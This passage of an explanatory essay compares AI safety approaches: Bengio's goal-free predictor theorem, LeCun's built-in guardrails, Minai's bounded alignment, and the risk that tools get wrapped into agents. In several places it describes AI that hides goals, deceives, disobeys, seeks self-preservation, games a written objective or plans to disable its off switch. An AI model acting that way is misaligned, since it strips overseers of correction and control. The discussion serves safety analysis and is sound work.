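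Their main safeguard is *consequence-invariant* training. Training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. In the toy example, a fully consequence-invariant predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so it can't favor 10 over −10. It could still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, as the paper acknowledges.

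The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when all the networks that could exist before training are grouped by similar training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem provides no reassurance.

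The result therefore depends almost entirely on R and C, and nobody has measured either for a large network. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false assurances of safety that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Their argument about training is good, but the one about rarity is weaker, because a single goal inside a network could coordinate a million answers, and a simple goal might not take up much of the network. They reply that even this would require a rare pattern of errors, but that is an argument about plausibility and not part of the proof.

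The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, and it only partly solves the problem of making a network's answers reflect everything it has learned. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

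In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. The theorem gives that confidence a more formal basis, but it doesn't show that a competitive system can meet its conditions. The podcast host Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio that April, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

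### Built-in guardrails

LeCun keeps the goals and adds limits to them. His planner picks actions by minimizing a cost function, and he argues that engineers could build in *guardrail objectives* that every plan has to satisfy, whatever task the user sets. A kitchen robot might have to keep its knife at least a meter from people, and it would check the predicted result of each plan against that rule before moving.

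A limit that the planner applies to every plan has an advantage over training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. A clever prompt can sometimes get a chatbot to comply, but it can't remove the planner's limit. The limit must be absolute, though. If coming too close only adds a penalty of 50, the robot will do it whenever that avoids a penalty of 60 elsewhere.

The main premise is that engineers can state the limits in terms the machine can check. "Stay one meter from people" is one of the easiest limits to state this way, and even that needs a trained network to recognize a person. "Don't manipulate anyone" needs a network that can judge what counts as manipulation. A planner that searches through many plans may find one that this network wrongly accepts, or one whose harm the world model fails to predict. Guardrails therefore look promising for physical robots with a narrow range of dangerous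 actions, but much less promising for an AI that gives political advice.

### Minai's warning about lifelike agents

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the engineer Ali Minai argues that general intelligence and full control are incompatible. He contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience and transparency, with performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. A robot that waits tables or cares for the elderly would need all the performance attributes, he says, because its owner can't foresee every situation or approve every step. But the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Since it would keep learning, it could also lose the good behavior it had when it left the factory.

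Minai expects such agents to have drives like those of animals, including self-preservation, and values spread through everything from perception to memory. Loosemore hoped that motivation spread this way, as in his Swarm Relaxation, would make AI stable. Minai expects only *bounded alignment*, meaning that an agent's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He compares today's method of training a model on everything and correcting it afterwards to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. He would teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do with children.

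Agents that almost always make acceptable decisions may not be good enough. If a million agents each make 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9999% are acceptable, they still make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day. People can tolerate that if the worst result is rudeness to a customer, but not if it is the release of a pathogen.

The conclusion comes partly from Minai's definition, under which a generally intelligent agent exploits its surroundings *on its own behalf*. An AI that only works on other people's requests doesn't meet this definition, however capable it is. Drexler's point about selection is a good answer to the claim that self-preservation is necessary, and current agents already do long and varied work without the lifelong learning that Minai considers essential. Minai's warning is stronger for robots that keep learning on their own for years, because nobody can test the final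 version in advance.

### Reading a goal or testing a network

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent has the written goal "Keep waiting times as short as possible." A manager who reads the goal might notice that the agent could meet it by turning away patients who need long appointments, and can then fix the wording in a minute. If nobody notices, the mistake affects every appointment the agent makes, and a more capable agent will find more ways to exploit it.

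Now suppose the agent has no such sentence and has been trained on thousands of examples of good scheduling. It has probably learned that urgent cases come first and that nobody should turn away a frightened patient, so one badly chosen example is unlikely to ruin its judgment. It can also treat a flu epidemic differently from a quiet week. But the manager can't read its priorities, and testing reveals only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. Minai makes the same complaint about measuring a language model's values by asking it questions. Retraining the agent to fix one fault may also change something else.

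An inspectable goal is more useful when people can easily spot its mistakes by reading it and have time to correct them. If the task instead depends on many small considerations that nobody can list, motivation spread across a network is more useful. For the most dangerous actions, it seems best to combine a network that can take context into account with a written limit that it can't override.

Today's language agents already have a written goal and a network that interprets it. But a reader can check only the written goal, and may take a sensible goal as proof that the agent is sensible.

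### How a tool becomes an agent

The most practical objection to AI without goals is that people will add them. Someone with access to a Scientist AI could ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and warn that users might create it by accident. Programmers had already turned language models into agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote their paper.

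The loop can also bring back the risks of a goal-driven system. If the user always takes the plan most likely to succeed, the user and predictor together behave much like a machine that maximizes success, and a plan that includes disabling the off switch may score well. An honest predictor would at least disclose that step if somebody asked about the off switch. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a second copy of the predictor to estimate the harm from each answer and withhold answers that are too risky. They add that this guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

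Competition makes it harder to leave such checks in place. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions, each taking an AI ten minutes and a human reviewer four hours. The project takes about 83 hours with the reviewer and a little over three without, so a company that drops the reviewer works 25 times as fast, at least until something goes wrong. Drexler's officials are in the same position as this reviewer. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that his services model implies only that advanced AI needn't be agentic by default, and that there may be pressures toward agency.

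Even Bengio's group plans to go beyond prediction. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio presented AI without agency as a possible first step towards safe agents, and LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. This plan is reasonable because an agent built on an honest predictor should be easier to check than one with hidden aims. But the 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent, so the agent would need its own safety case.

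A safer design also helps only where people use it. Suppose it cuts the risk from each system that uses it by 90%, but only 70% of powerful systems do. If every system contributes equally, the total risk falls by 63%. It falls by less if the developers who refuse the design are the most reckless. Bengio and colleagues say that technical safeguards have to come with laws and international treaties, because whoever controls a predictor can also run it without the guardrail.
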